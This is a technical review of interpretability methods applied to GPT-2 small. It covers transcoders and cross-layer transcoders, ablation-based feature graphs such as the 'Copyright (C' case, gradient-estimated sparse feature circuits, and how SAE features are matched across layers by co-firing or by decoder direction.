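Studying a few neurons at a time does not solve this problem either. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), by Dunefsky and colleagues, notes that an interpretable feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing a feature through them produces either an unmanageably large circuit or an account that does not separate what holds in general from what holds for one text.

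### Transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues therefore replace the MLP with a transcoder, the sparse substitute that Ge and colleagues also used. Its features have encoder and decoder vectors like those of an SAE. With the normalisation scale held fixed, a feature j with activation z(j) contributes directly to a feature i of a later block's transcoder in proportion to

z(j) × (d(j) · w(i))

The nonlinearity is now inside z(j), and only a few features are active on any token. The connection between two features is the number d(j) · w(i), which depends only on the weights and is the same for every text. You can therefore list the earlier features that could drive feature i before running the model, then use a particular text to see which of them are active. The list alone would be misleading, because two features can have a strong connection and never be active in the same text.

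The same approach works across tokens. If a head carries feature j from token s to token t, its contribution becomes

A(t, s) × z(j) × (w(i) · M d(j))

again with normalisation held fixed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the general form that researchers now use to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how the active features in one text influence each other and the output. Each link is the activation of the source feature multiplied by a weight, and the weight combines the source's decoder vector, the target's encoder vector and everything that lies between them, with the attention weights held fixed as well.

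A blind case study can test whether the connections are informative, and Dunefsky and colleagues used this method on GPT-2 small. The researcher tries to work out what a transcoder feature responds to from its connections and activations, without reading the texts on which it fires. This helps because someone who already knows the answer can easily find connections that seem to explain it.

A split through a transcoder is only approximate, unlike a split by head. Even where the transcoder's output closely matches the MLP's, the MLP may compute that output through different intermediate steps.

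### Features that write to several blocks

Suppose, in another invented case, that the MLP of block 3 writes two units of a "French" feature and the MLP of block 4 reads them and adds a third unit. With one transcoder per block, each transcoder will probably have its own "French" feature, with a connection between the two. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of such transcoders, which tend to learn separate versions of the same feature at every layer and so fill the graph with near-duplicates.

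A cross-layer transcoder avoids the duplicates. Each of its features reads the MLP input of one block but has a separate decoder vector for that block and for every later one. Let d(j, K) be the vector that feature j adds in block K. The network then approximates block K's MLP output as

the sum of z(j) × d(j, K) over all features j that read at blocks 0 to K, plus a constant vector

GPT-2 small needs 78 sets of decoder vectors for this instead of 12. In the example, one "French" feature would now read at block 3, add two units there and add one more in block 4.

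A cross-layer transcoder changes what a layer number means. The split by component still attributes the third unit to block 4's MLP, and removing that MLP would remove the unit. The transcoder attributes it to a feature of block 3, because the input to block 3's MLP was enough to predict what block 4 would write. These attributions can both be correct, but only the first locates the write, while the second indicates how early the information needed for it was available. The transcoder may also skip a step that matters in the model, because it is trained to match each MLP's output regardless of what that MLP had to read to produce it.

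The decoder vector d(j, 4) can point in the opposite direction to d(j, 3). One feature would then represent both a write in block 3 and its partial removal in block 4. Detecting removal therefore requires inspecting the decoder vectors block by block, because their sum shows only what is left.

Cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 are now easier to obtain. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training them, reports that they explain roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the variance in GPT-2 and in the larger Llama-3.2-1B. It also reports a replacement score of about 0.8, meaning that about four fifths of the influence from input to output in its attribution graphs passes through features rather than error terms. For the GPT-2 prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', the score was 0.77. The features therefore leave a good deal of the computation unexplained, and that part could include the write being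 looked for.

### The greater-than task

We can compare these methods on a task where GPT-2 small should continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a two-digit number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien, in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), used interventions to show that certain MLP neurons together suppress the years before the starting year and promote the years after it. The neurons they examined most closely are in block 10.

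Dunefsky and colleagues studied the same task with transcoders and also identified block 10's MLP, which receives information about the starting year through head 9.1. Kissane and colleagues had linked this head to features for succession, which fire in sequences such as "16, 17". So block 10's MLP writes the comparison at the last token, as a preference among the possible answers, but it depends on head 9.1 to bring the year there from another token.

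The interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on 100 million tokens of web text, as described in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. The transcoder had 49,152 features for each block, or 589,824 in total, of which 79 were active on average. The reported token accuracy was 59 per cent, presumably the share of tokens on which the model still makes the same top prediction when the transcoder replaces all its MLPs.

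Goodfire drew an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt. As expected, many of its paths run from the token "11" to the last token. The researchers took the 16 features with the strongest links to each of the ten highest-scoring answers. They then computed each feature's direct effect on every possible answer, for every possible starting year, by adding up its decoder vectors and applying the output matrix.

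The results only partly resemble those of Hanna and colleagues. The feature most strongly linked to the answer "18" reads at block 8 and promotes large numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Other features are much narrower. One is active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promotes answers from 10 to about 30, and another responds only to the year 11. One influential feature works against the task by promoting small numbers. Goodfire also found features for other numerical patterns, including one that promotes even answers after odd starting years and another that promotes multiples of 5.

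Some of this mismatch may come from the method. Goodfire chose all its features using a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues pooled many prompts. With a prompt about 1711, we would expect to find features tuned to years near 11. Goodfire also plotted each feature separately. Narrow features could together produce a clean comparison, but separate plots can't show whether these do.

The layers also look different. The features Goodfire describes seem, from their index numbers, to read at blocks 7 to 9, not block 10. This doesn't necessarily conflict, because a cross-layer feature that reads at block 8 can write into the output of block 10's MLP. Goodfire summed each feature's decoder vectors before measuring its effect on the answers, so the plots don't show which block produces the effect.

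The feature that responds only to the year 11 apparently reads at block 7, before head 9.1 runs. Goodfire analysed features at the last token only, so some information about the starting year must reach that token through an earlier head, though head 9.1 may still be the main route.

Goodfire reported no interventions on these features. Its results therefore agree with those of Hanna and colleagues only about direct effects on the output. It remains unknown whether removing, say, the feature for even numbers would make GPT-2 small's predictions worse.

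## What do ablations of one feature at a time show?

Splitting a feature by source shows what each component added, but only an ablation shows what later layers would have computed without the feature.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) ablated features one at a time to trace where a small model's prediction of a closing bracket comes from. They started with a feature in the last layer that fires inside parentheses and promotes variants of ")". They sampled 20 contexts in which it fired at no less than half its maximum strength, ablated each feature of the previous layer in turn, and ranked those features by how much the bracket feature weakened. They repeated this for the top-ranked features, layer by layer, to build a tree. Many linked features in successive layers had similar meanings and pointed in similar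 directions.

This tree led David Udell to ask whether models trained on real text are generally this easy to interpret. His *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* applies the idea to every layer of GPT-2 small. He concluded that a few strong features propagate forward through the model, and that the graphs show which layer writes each one and which layer removes it.

### The algorithm

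Udell places an SAE before each of the 12 blocks and chooses one prompt and one token to study. The procedure is then:

1. Run the model normally and record the activation of every SAE feature.
2. Set one feature of the layer-N SAE to zero and run the model on from there.
3. Record how much the activation of every feature in the layer-(N+1) SAE changes.
4. Repeat for every feature in every layer.
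5. For each pair of neighbouring layers, keep only the k largest changes, whether positive or negative. These are the edges of the graph.
6. Discard edges that don't join up with others into paths longer than one edge.

A negative change means that the later feature weakened without the earlier one, so the earlier feature was strengthening it. A positive change means that the earlier feature was suppressing the later one.

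The ablation leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place. Udell's code rebuilds the stream twice, once with feature i and once without it, and adds the difference between the two versions to the original stream x. Everything except feature i cancels out, so the altered stream is

x′ = x − f(i) d(i)

where f(i) is the feature's activation and d(i) its decoder vector. If the code had replaced the stream with the SAE's reconstruction, it would have mixed the effect of removing the feature with the damage from an imperfect reconstruction.

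"Set to zero" is slightly misleading, because the subtraction may leave the feature partly active. If x′ were passed through the same SAE again, the feature's pre-activation would be f(i) × (1 − w(i) · d(i)), where w(i) is the encoder vector. This is zero only if w(i) · d(i) equals 1. Cunningham and colleagues used one unit vector as both encoder and decoder, so in their SAEs the same subtraction brings the pre-activation to exactly zero. Where the two vectors differ, the pre-activation can stay above zero or fall below it.

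The procedure takes a lot of compute. With 24,576 features in each SAE, the 11 pairs of neighbouring layers require about 270,000 ablations, and each pair has about 604 million possible edges. Doubling the size of the SAEs would double the number of ablations and quadruple the number of possible edges. One could skip most of the ablations, though, because subtracting a feature that is inactive on every token (f(i) = 0) changes nothing.

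### Four graphs for one prompt

Udell's main example is the prompt "Copyright (C", which GPT-2 small processes as three tokens: "Copyright", "(" and "C". After "C", the model gives ")" a probability of 82.3 per cent. The next most likely token is "VS", at 0.9 per cent.

The algorithm produced four separate graphs for this token. The features in one all concern being inside parentheses, two graphs concern words beginning with C, and the fourth concerns acronyms. Udell later tested each graph by ablating features from it. His controls show that those features came from layers 3 to 7 in the parentheses graph, 3 to 9 in one C-words graph, 1 to 10 in the other, and 4 to 10 in the acronyms graph.

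Features 11/667 and 11/8100 are both strongly raised in the shorter C-words graph and strongly lowered in the acronym graph, so their activation in the normal run results from opposing influences. Both graphs therefore extend to layer 11. Because edges join only neighbouring layers, the shorter C-words graph must also contain a layer-10 feature, which Udell's test left in place.

The two ends of a path in the graph suggest which blocks wrote and removed a feature. The layer-3 SAE reads the stream before block 3, so if a path begins with a layer-3 feature that has no strong edge from layer 2, block 2 seems to have written it. If a path ends at a layer-7 feature, block 7 seems to have removed it, because that is the only block between the feature and the layer-8 SAE. So if the features that Udell ablated make up the whole parentheses path, block 2 wrote "inside parentheses" and block 7 removed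 it. By the same reasoning, block 0 wrote the first feature of the longer C-words path, and block 3 wrote the first feature of the acronym path.

None of the four graphs connects to layer 0, whose SAE takes only the embeddings as input. Udell suspected that attention layers wrote these features, rather than the embedding of the current token.

### Tests on other prompts

Udell checked each path on a new prompt that fits its apparent meaning, ablating all the chosen features at once. As a control, he ablated feature number 0 in each of the same layers. The prompts were:

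- for parentheses, "In a Lisp dialect, every expression begins with ( and ends with"
- for both C-words paths, "According to a new report from C"
- for acronyms, "Foreign Direct Investment (F"

The table shows what happened to the most likely next token on each prompt, in percentage points.

| Path | Layers ablated | Token | Probability before | Loss from ablating the path | Loss in the control |
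|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parentheses | 3–7 | ")" | 42.2 | 42.2 | 3.0 |
| C-words, shorter | 3–9 | "NET" | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.8 |
| C-words, longer | 1–10 | "NET" | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Acronyms | 4–10 | "DI" | 99.9 | 80.7 | 1.5 |

The clearest result is for parentheses, where ablating the path also reduced the probabilities of ")." and ")," from 14.9 and 4.8 per cent to zero. The probability of the opening bracket rose by 32.6 percentage points, making it the most likely token. The model apparently still predicted some kind of bracket, but no longer a closing one.

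On the acronym prompt, "irms", which would complete "Firms", gained 19.4 points. Most of the other tokens that gained would also complete ordinary words beginning with F, such as "Fares", "Facing" and "Failing". Udell had found the path on a prompt ending in C, so the result suggests that it isn't tied to one letter. The control had a larger effect than its 1.5-point loss suggests, because the prediction started so close to certainty. It cut the odds in favour of "DI" from roughly 1,000 to 1 to about 60 to 1. Ablating the path cut them much further, to about 1 to 4.

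For the C-words paths, the fall in "NET" is no evidence for Udell's interpretation, since ablating arbitrary features had the same effect. For the shorter path, however, the changes in other tokens support it. In the control, the largest gains went to "Q", "red", "AG" and "ough", which still continue a word or abbreviation that starts with C. When the path itself was ablated, the full stop gained 29.2 points and the comma 6.1, as though "C" were already complete. Ablating the path also removed all 10.4 points from "iti", compared with 1.9 in the control.

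The longer path is harder to interpret as a path for C-words in general. Ablating it raised the probabilities of "ri", "rain" and "uy" most, so the model was still completing words that begin with C. Most of the tokens that lost probability were in capitals, such as "NET", "IO" and "TV". The path may have more to do with continuing in capitals, although "iti" also lost 4.9 points and one prompt isn't enough to tell.

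The controls have a weakness too, because Udell matched them to the paths by layer and number of features but not by how strongly the features fire. Ablating an inactive feature does nothing, so a control can have little effect simply because most of its features were inactive. The large effect on "NET" shows that at least one control feature was active on that prompt. A fairer comparison would use several control sets for each path, made of features that fire on the same tokens as the path's features and with similar strength.

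These tests also can't locate a write, because they ablate features in five to ten layers together. But they raise a problem for the idea that block 7 removed the parentheses feature. Ablating features in layers 3 to 7 eliminated the prediction of ")", and any effect on the output has to pass through the stream before block 8. So the information must still have been there after block 7, perhaps spread over several features or held in the reconstruction error. If the path really ends at layer 7, it is more accurate to say that block 7 transformed the feature than that it removed it.

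### The checks that gave less support

Udell also tried the reverse test, ablating every SAE feature except those on the path. This wrecked the model's predictions, so he concluded that the strongest version of his hypothesis, that each graph is a circuit that works by itself, must be false.

He then ablated the paths on hundreds of short passages from OpenWebText and averaged the effects on the logits. He found no clear pattern, only noise. He would have preferred no effect, since most of the passages were unrelated to the features. In a discussion below the study, one reader suggested that the noise reflects general interference between features, whose directions are only approximately perpendicular.

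Under the ablation formula, an inactive feature contributes exactly nothing to x′, so the noise must come from passages where at least one feature on the path fired. Either these features respond to more than their labels suggest, or overlapping features sometimes push them over their thresholds. Averaging over the passages could also hide a consistent effect in the few where a path's meaning applies. Udell described the test as quick, and in a footnote to his later work he reports, without giving figures, that the results are less noisy on a larger sample.

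For one pair of features, he multiplied the activation of 3/953 by a range of factors, not just zero, and recorded the response of 4/7780. The response was almost linear, with a single discontinuity, so for this pair at least, removing the feature completely gives a fair idea of what smaller changes would do. The result also fits a much simpler explanation of the edge, that the layer-3 feature stayed in the residual stream and the layer-4 SAE detected it there.

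### What an edge measures

Block N adds its output o(N) to the stream, so ablating feature i of layer N affects a feature j of layer N+1 in two ways:

change in p(j) = −f(i) × (w(j) · d(i)) + w(j) · (o′(N) − o(N))

Here p(j) is the pre-activation of feature j, and o′(N) is what block N writes after the ablation. The first term of the sum would be there even if block N did nothing, because the ablation removes f(i) d(i) from the stream and the next SAE no longer detects it. The second term is the change in what the block writes.

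An edge in one of Udell's graphs combines both effects. If features i and j have nearly the same direction, the edge between them will be strong even when block N doesn't use the feature. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that linked features often point in similar directions, and each of Udell's paths keeps the same meaning from layer to layer. Many of his edges may therefore show only that a direction persisted.

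This doesn't make such paths useless, since a feature that stays in the stream is available to every later block. But it means that the evidence about writing and removal comes from the places where edges are missing, and an edge can be missing for several reasons. Here are three invented cases in which a path seems to stop at a layer-7 feature. The numbers are changes in the pre-activation of a layer-8 feature:

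| What happens | From removing the feature from the stream | From the change in block 7's output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 7 reads the feature and cancels it | −9.0 | +8.6 | −0.4 |
| The layer-8 SAE splits the direction over four features | −2.2 for each | 0 | −2.2 for each |
| The feature persists, but k other edges are larger | −9.0 | 0 | −9.0 |

The top row is the only one in which a block removed anything. The 8.6 is positive because block 7 normally writes the negative of what it reads. When the feature is ablated, the block has nothing to cancel, so it stops writing that negative vector. Calculating the two terms separately distinguishes the cases and takes little extra work, because the persistence term requires only the feature's activation and two SAE vectors.

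The same calculation is useful for the positive and negative edges to 11/667 and 11/8100. A layer-10 feature can appear to suppress one of these two layer-11 features merely because its decoder vector has a negative dot product with that feature's encoder vector, even if block 10 did nothing.

A second check applies the exact split by source to the first feature in a path. If block 2 wrote the first parentheses feature, its direct contribution should account for most of the feature's pre-activation. If blocks 0, 1 and 2 each supply a third, the feature built up gradually and happened to cross the SAE's threshold, or Udell's cutoff, at layer 3.

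### The cutoff and the missing links to layer 0

Udell keeps the same number of edges for each pair of layers, so the minimum size for keeping an edge varies from pair to pair. An edge of size 5 might be among the largest between layers 2 and 3 but too small to keep between layers 9 and 10, where activations may be larger. A path could then end at layer 9 even though the feature continues unchanged. Rerunning the last two steps with different values of k would show which paths still end at the same layer.

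The algorithm keeps only paths longer than one edge, so it also excludes short-lived features. A feature needs counterparts in at least three successive SAEs to form two edges. If block 2 writes a feature and block 4 removes it, the feature is present only in the layer-3 and layer-4 SAEs. That gives one edge, so the algorithm discards it. The graphs can therefore make persistent features look more typical of the stream than they are.

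Udell studied the last token, but his published code sets a feature to zero at every token in the prompt, which bears on the missing links to layer 0. The code ablates a feature that fires on "(" at that token, where an attention head would have to read it. If a head in block 0 copied that feature to "C", the ablation would weaken the features the head normally writes at "C", and this would appear as an edge from layer 0 to layer 1.

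So attention in block 0 doesn't explain why there is no such edge. A head in block 2 could have brought the bracket information to "C", and the path would then not need to reach layer 0. But there should then be an edge from a layer-2 feature at "(" to the layer-3 feature at "C", and the path would begin one layer earlier than the tests suggest.

Udell's explanation is even less convincing for C-words. The current token is "C", so its own embedding already contains the relevant information and no head has to copy it from another token. The missing edge may instead result from the cutoff, or the layer-0 SAE may represent the token with several features, in which case ablating only one might have little effect. Ablating them together would test the second explanation.

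### Estimating the effects with gradients

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, found a much cheaper way to build this kind of graph. Udell, who was already working on his own when an earlier version of the paper came out, credits it with making such graphs scalable. The method uses attribution patching, so it estimates effects from gradients. Let y be a measure of the model's output, such as the negative log probability of the correct token. If a feature normally has activation a and one wants to know what would happen if it had the value a′ instead, the estimate is

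effect on y ≈ (∂y/∂a) × (a′ − a)

For an ablation to zero, a′ = 0, so the estimate becomes −a × ∂y/∂a. One backward pass gives the gradients for all features.

An edge runs from an earlier feature u to a later feature v, and its estimated effect is

effect of u on y through v ≈ (∂y/∂v) × (∂v/∂u) × (u′ − u)

with everything between u and v held fixed in the calculation of ∂v/∂u. This differs from Udell's edges in two useful ways. An edge counts only to the extent that it affects the output, so a feature that persists without influencing the prediction gets a small value. And because Marks and colleagues also use SAEs on the attention and MLP outputs, they can separate the part of a feature that simply stays in the stream from the part that passes through a block's attention layer or MLP. An SAE on the stream alone can point only to a block. A reply in the forum thread *SAE sparse feature graph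 using only residual layers* describes the choice in similar terms: stream SAEs are enough for someone content to talk about features, but not for someone who wants to say what a head or an MLP does.

The gradient describes only very small changes, and zeroing a feature is often a large one. For example, if a neuron outputs max(0, a − 1) and a = 2, zeroing a lowers the output by 1, but the gradient estimate is a fall of 2. The gradient can also underestimate the effect. When GPT-2 small gives "DI" a probability of 99.9 per cent, the gradient of the negative log probability with respect to that token's logit is only about −0.001, so it is a poor guide to an ablation that lowers the probability by 80.7 percentage points.

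Marks and colleagues therefore also use integrated gradients. They average the gradient at ten evenly spaced points between a′ and a, then multiply the average by a′ − a. In the neuron example, the ten points are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.8. The gradient is 1 at the four points above the threshold and 0 elsewhere, so the estimated fall is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, much closer to the true value of 1.

One comparison of estimated and exact effects used 30 inputs in Pythia-70M, a model with six blocks. The single-gradient estimates were generally good, but they were too small for the MLP in block 0 and for the residual stream in early layers. Integrated gradients improved the estimates considerably. The results are shown as scatter plots with no summary statistic, and they don't cover GPT-2 small. If the same errors occur there, single-gradient estimates would be least reliable in the early layers,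 where Udell's graphs also lack connections.

Their circuits did much better than Udell's in the test that keeps only the chosen features. Marks and colleagues measured this as

faithfulness = (y for the circuit − y for the empty circuit) / (y for the full model − y for the empty circuit)

where y is now a measure of how strongly the model prefers the right verb form in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". About 100 features and error terms were enough to account for most of the performance of Pythia-70M, and about 500 for Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google.

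Marks and colleagues set everything outside the circuit to its average value, whereas Udell set it to zero, which takes the stream much further from its normal values. Marks and colleagues also used circuits with many more features and left the first third of the model out of the test because features there depend on specific words. Their circuits could include reconstruction errors, and removing the stream SAEs' errors severely damaged the results. Udell's failure therefore shows that his short paths aren't sufficient when everything else is set to zero, but not that a sufficient set would have to be very large.

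Marks and colleagues could also treat the same feature at two tokens as two separate nodes, which avoids the ambiguity of ablating a feature everywhere. In "The girls that the teacher sees", Pythia-70M detects the plural subject at "girls", and attention carries this information to the end of the clause, where it helps predict "have". Their circuit for this has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, because they kept it small enough to label by hand.

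### A negative result on GPT-2 small

In a later project, David Udell and his collaborators applied the gradient method to GPT-2 small, beginning with "Copyright (C" and using only the stream SAEs. The strongest path they recovered was again for C-words, so the gradient estimate and the full set of ablations agreed on at least one structure. The agreement is partial, and C-words were the case where Udell's controls had worked worst.

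They then added SAEs for the attention and MLP outputs and looked at five prompts. For each, they took the feature with the largest estimated effect on the prediction and checked whether it promoted the token the model favoured. It did for two of the five, where the favoured tokens were a closing bracket and "question" (after "To be or not to be, that is the"). For "Make America Great", the top feature promoted capitalised transition words, although the model gave "Again" a probability of 95 per cent. For "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", it promoted various surnames that go with Michael.

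Looking further upstream didn't help. In both successful cases, two of the three strongest upstream features had no clear meaning, and the third responded to casual exclamations. The exclamation feature and one of the unclear features were the same in both cases. The researchers still thought that ablating a clearly interpretable path had sensible effects on the logits, but they complained that they couldn't tell from the graphs why the model wrote what it did.

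Features that contribute to predicting both a closing bracket and the word "question" probably do something general, such as supporting the prediction of any token. A baseline of zero counts their full effect. Using contrasting prompts, as Marks and colleagues did for verb agreement, would cancel much of that effect and might reveal more specific causes. The five prompts in this project don't rule out such causes.

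The researchers blamed the SAEs, each of which describes the stream at only one point, and suggested that features spanning several layers are needed. They based this suggestion on Anthropic's success with cross-layer transcoders in a larger model. The evidence on GPT-2 small is mixed, because Goodfire used such a transcoder there and recovered only part of the known greater-than mechanism.

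## How many features appear, persist and vanish at each layer?

Udell's graphs follow a few features through one prompt. To measure what share of the stream's features appear or vanish at each layer, researchers have to match features between neighbouring SAEs over a large amount of text. They have done this either by the tokens the features fire on or by decoder direction. The two methods give very different counts for GPT-2 small, and the reasons for the difference help clarify what "vanished" means here.

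### Matching features by when they fire

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens from the Pile through GPT-2 small and Bloom's twelve SAEs. They used four measures of similarity to compare each feature with every feature of the next layer's SAE, about 6.6 billion pairs.

For an earlier feature u and a later feature v, the Pearson correlation measures how closely the two activations rise and fall together:

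r = Σ (u − ū)(v − v̄) / √( Σ (u − ū)² × Σ (v − v̄)² )

The sums run over all tokens, and ū and v̄ are the mean activations. The other three measures depend only on whether a feature is active, which Balcells and colleagues define as reaching 20 per cent of its own maximum. If u is active on n(u) tokens, v on n(v) tokens and both on n(u, v) tokens, then

Jaccard similarity = n(u, v) / (n(u) + n(v) − n(u, v))

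sufficiency = n(u, v) / n(u)

necessity = n(u, v) / n(v)

Sufficiency is the share of tokens activating u that also activate v, and necessity is the share of tokens activating v that had also activated u.

Suppose u fires on 1,000 tokens in passages about evidence of any kind, and v fires on only the 400 of them that concern court cases. If both features always fire at the same strength, the four measures come out like this:

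| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.63 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.40 |
| Sufficiency | 0.40 |
| Necessity | 1.00 |

The later feature never fires without the earlier one, but necessity is the only measure that shows this. In a similar real case, feature 2/24349 responds to evidence in court cases, economics and science, and feature 4/8314, two layers later, responds to evidence in court.

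Most pairs of features hardly ever fire together. Between layers 4 and 5, 86 per cent of pairs did so on ten or fewer of 10 million tokens, and a correlation based on so few tokens can arise by chance. Balcells and colleagues therefore recomputed the correlations with 100 million tokens and found a mean absolute difference of only 0.00019. But most of the correlations are close to zero with either sample, so the average gives little evidence of how much the few high values that matter for matching changed.

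### The 0.95 threshold and the counts

Balcells and colleagues count a feature as passing through to the next layer if at least one feature there has a correlation of 0.95 or more with it. A feature disappears if it has no such match in the next layer, and appears if it has none in the previous layer. By this standard, more than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer, rising to about 80 per cent in the later layers. They suggest that earlier layers may build up features for later use, which the model then drops from the residual stream.

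They chose the threshold by a kind of binary search. Starting at 0.5, the experimenter looked at random pairs of features with about that correlation, read GPT-3.5's short descriptions of the two features, and judged whether they meant the same thing. The experimenter then moved the threshold up or down depending on the answer, and repeated this until the remaining range was narrow.

The threshold relies on descriptions that Balcells and colleagues found to be often wrong. For example, GPT-3.5 described feature 3/7661 as "names followed by a country or position" and feature 4/19195 as the word "aur", but both respond to "aur" and their correlation is 0.998. Anyone judging by the descriptions would call them different features and set a higher threshold. Errors like this probably made the threshold too strict and the measured turnover too high.

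A correlation threshold of 0.95 is strict. If two features fire at constant strength and the later one fires on a subset of the earlier one's tokens, their correlation is roughly the square root of the share of those tokens it keeps, so it must keep about 90 per cent to reach 0.95. A feature that stops firing on 15 per cent of its tokens between layers would therefore count as one disappearance and one appearance.

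Dead features, which never fire, may also inflate the counts. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) lists 14 to 20 per cent of SAE features in layers 0 to 3 as dead, and almost none from layer 5 on. A dead feature can't correlate with any other feature, so it has no counterpart in the layer before or after. But dead features would raise turnover in the early layers, and the increase towards 80 per cent comes later.

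The features that do pass through can last a long time. One chain responds to the word "panic":

| Feature | Correlation with its match in the next layer |
|---|---|
| 0/21891 | 0.97 |
| 1/19235 | 0.99 |
| 2/20272 | 0.99 |
| 3/18762 | 0.99 |
| 4/17895 | 0.98 |
| 5/21017 | 0.96 |

The last value means that a match exists in layer 6 as well. GPT-3.5 described these features variously as concerning panic and anxiety, intense fear, the word "panic", distress, urgency and the concept of panic. Someone reading only the descriptions might think that the model gradually refines an emotion, but the correlations suggest that the six features respond to much the same tokens. (High correlations between neighbours don't quite guarantee a high one between the two ends. With these values, the correlation between the layer-0 and layer-5 features could in principle be as low as 0.64.)

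### Features that merge and split

Many of the features without a match have clearly related features in the next layer. Balcells and colleagues looked for later features with exactly two earlier features whose necessity or sufficiency was at least 0.999. The later feature resembles an AND gate when both earlier features have high necessity, because it fires only when both do, and an OR gate when both have high sufficiency, because it fires when either does.

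Their AND example is 2/20513, which responds to mentions of Estonia. It practically never fires unless both 1/9238 (places in the Baltic region) and 1/12192 (place names, especially Estonia) are active. But this doesn't show that 2/20513 fires whenever the other two do, as it would have to in a true AND gate.

An OR example is 1/17435, which responds to "Life" and fires whenever 0/303 or 0/7012 does. GPT-3.5 described 0/303 as organisations with "Life" in their name, and the description of 0/7012 mentions MetLife Stadium and Half-Life. These descriptions can't be quite right, because the layer-0 SAE receives only the embeddings, which carry no information about the surrounding words. GPT-2 small has separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it, so more likely one feature responds to " Life" and the other to "Life" inside a compound. Block 0 then gives the two tokens a common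 feature.

Correlation matching would count this merger as a loss. If the two spellings were equally common and the later feature fired on nothing else, each earlier feature would correlate with it at about 0.71. The tally would then show two disappearances and one appearance, even though the model had lost at most the information about the space.

Splitting produces the reverse pattern. Balcells and colleagues looked for larger families of features using community detection, which groups graph nodes that have many strong links to one another. Many groups were simple chains with one feature per layer, like the one for "panic". In others, a general feature was followed in later layers by more specific ones. For instance, feature 5/16673 responds to "special" in several contexts, and 7/5871 responds mainly to "Special" in the titles of law enforcement officials.

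These results are correlational, so the researchers tested causation by ablating earlier features and recording the average change in later ones, using the same subtraction as Udell. For each measure, they aimed to test ten pairs from each tenth of the similarity range at each of the 11 transitions. The average effect grew with similarity for all four measures, though this was least clear for Jaccard. The researchers call the link between Pearson correlation and causal effect weak.

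The check can miss real causes, because ablating one of two earlier features does little if the other is enough to make the later feature fire. A pair can also pass the check when a feature merely stays in the stream, as in Udell's graphs, because ablating that feature still has an effect. So the ablations support the claim that many of these pairs share a cause in the stream, but they don't show that a block computed one feature from the other.

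### Did the vanished features leave the stream?

A feature with no match in the next SAE might still be in the stream, in the part that the next SAE fails to reconstruct. Balcells and colleagues tested this by projecting the next layer's reconstruction error onto the old feature's decoder direction. They compared the feature's activation with the projected error on tokens where the activation was at least 10 per cent of its maximum. If a feature had survived only in the error, the two values should rise together. They found no evidence of this and concluded that the vanished features no longer exist downstream, possibly because they had split or merged.

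The conclusion is stronger than the test allows. The strength of the old direction in the new stream has two parts:

x(L+1) · d = x̂(L+1) · d + ε(L+1) · d

Here x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and ε its error, and the test measures only the last term. An invented feature with a strength of 10 before block L shows how much that leaves open:

| What happens to the feature | Strength along d in the next stream | Part in the reconstruction | Part in the error |
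|---|---|---|---|
| It stays, and the next SAE misses it | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| It stays, and the next SAE splits it over several features | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Block L cancels it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Block L moves it to a perpendicular direction, which the next SAE misses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test would detect a feature only if it stays and the SAE misses it. If the direction has rotated, the error may still contain the information at full strength, but the projection is zero because the error has no component along the old direction. The projection is also zero when the next SAE splits the feature, even though nothing has left the stream.

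Measuring the total strength along d would distinguish a split feature from one that the block has cancelled or moved. A probe trained on the error vector could then test for the property in any direction, including a new one.

The test also covers a much narrower group of features than the 80 per cent, so its result can't be extended to all of them. Balcells and colleagues selected features whose necessity was below 0.4 for every feature in the next layer. They would have left out the general "evidence" feature in the example above, which has a necessity of 1.00 but still counts as vanished under the 0.95 threshold.

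### Matching features by direction

Balcells and colleagues also tried comparing decoder vectors by cosine similarity, but dropped the idea after unpromising early results. They doubted the method because the model might represent the same meaning along different directions in different layers, and because the comparison doesn't account for the text on which the features fire.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, did match the same SAEs by direction. They counted two features in neighbouring layers as a match if the cosine between their decoder vectors reached 0.3, about three times the average for random pairs. The shares without a match differ greatly from those that Balcells and colleagues found:

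| Transition | Unmatched by firing (correlation below 0.95) | Unmatched by direction (cosine below 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 to 1 | More than half | 86.8 per cent |
| Layer 1 to 2 | More than half | 16.0 per cent |
| Later layers | Rising to about 80 per cent | 30 to 40 per cent |

When features are compared by direction, by far the largest change happens in block 0. Block 1 changes little, and each later block leaves about a third of the features without a match. When features are compared by when they fire, turnover is high in every block and highest near the end of the model.

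Part of the gap comes from the thresholds. The direction count is lenient, because vectors with a cosine of 0.3 are still 73 degrees apart, whereas a correlation of 0.95 is strict. This partly explains the results in the later layers. If an "evidence" feature becomes a "court evidence" feature and keeps most of its direction, it persists under the direction count but vanishes under the correlation count.

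Thresholds can't explain the transition from layer 0 to layer 1, where the lenient count shows more change than the strict one. The layer-0 and layer-1 versions of the "panic" feature correlate at 0.97, so the feature survives block 0 in the sense that both versions fire on the same tokens. But their directions may have little in common.

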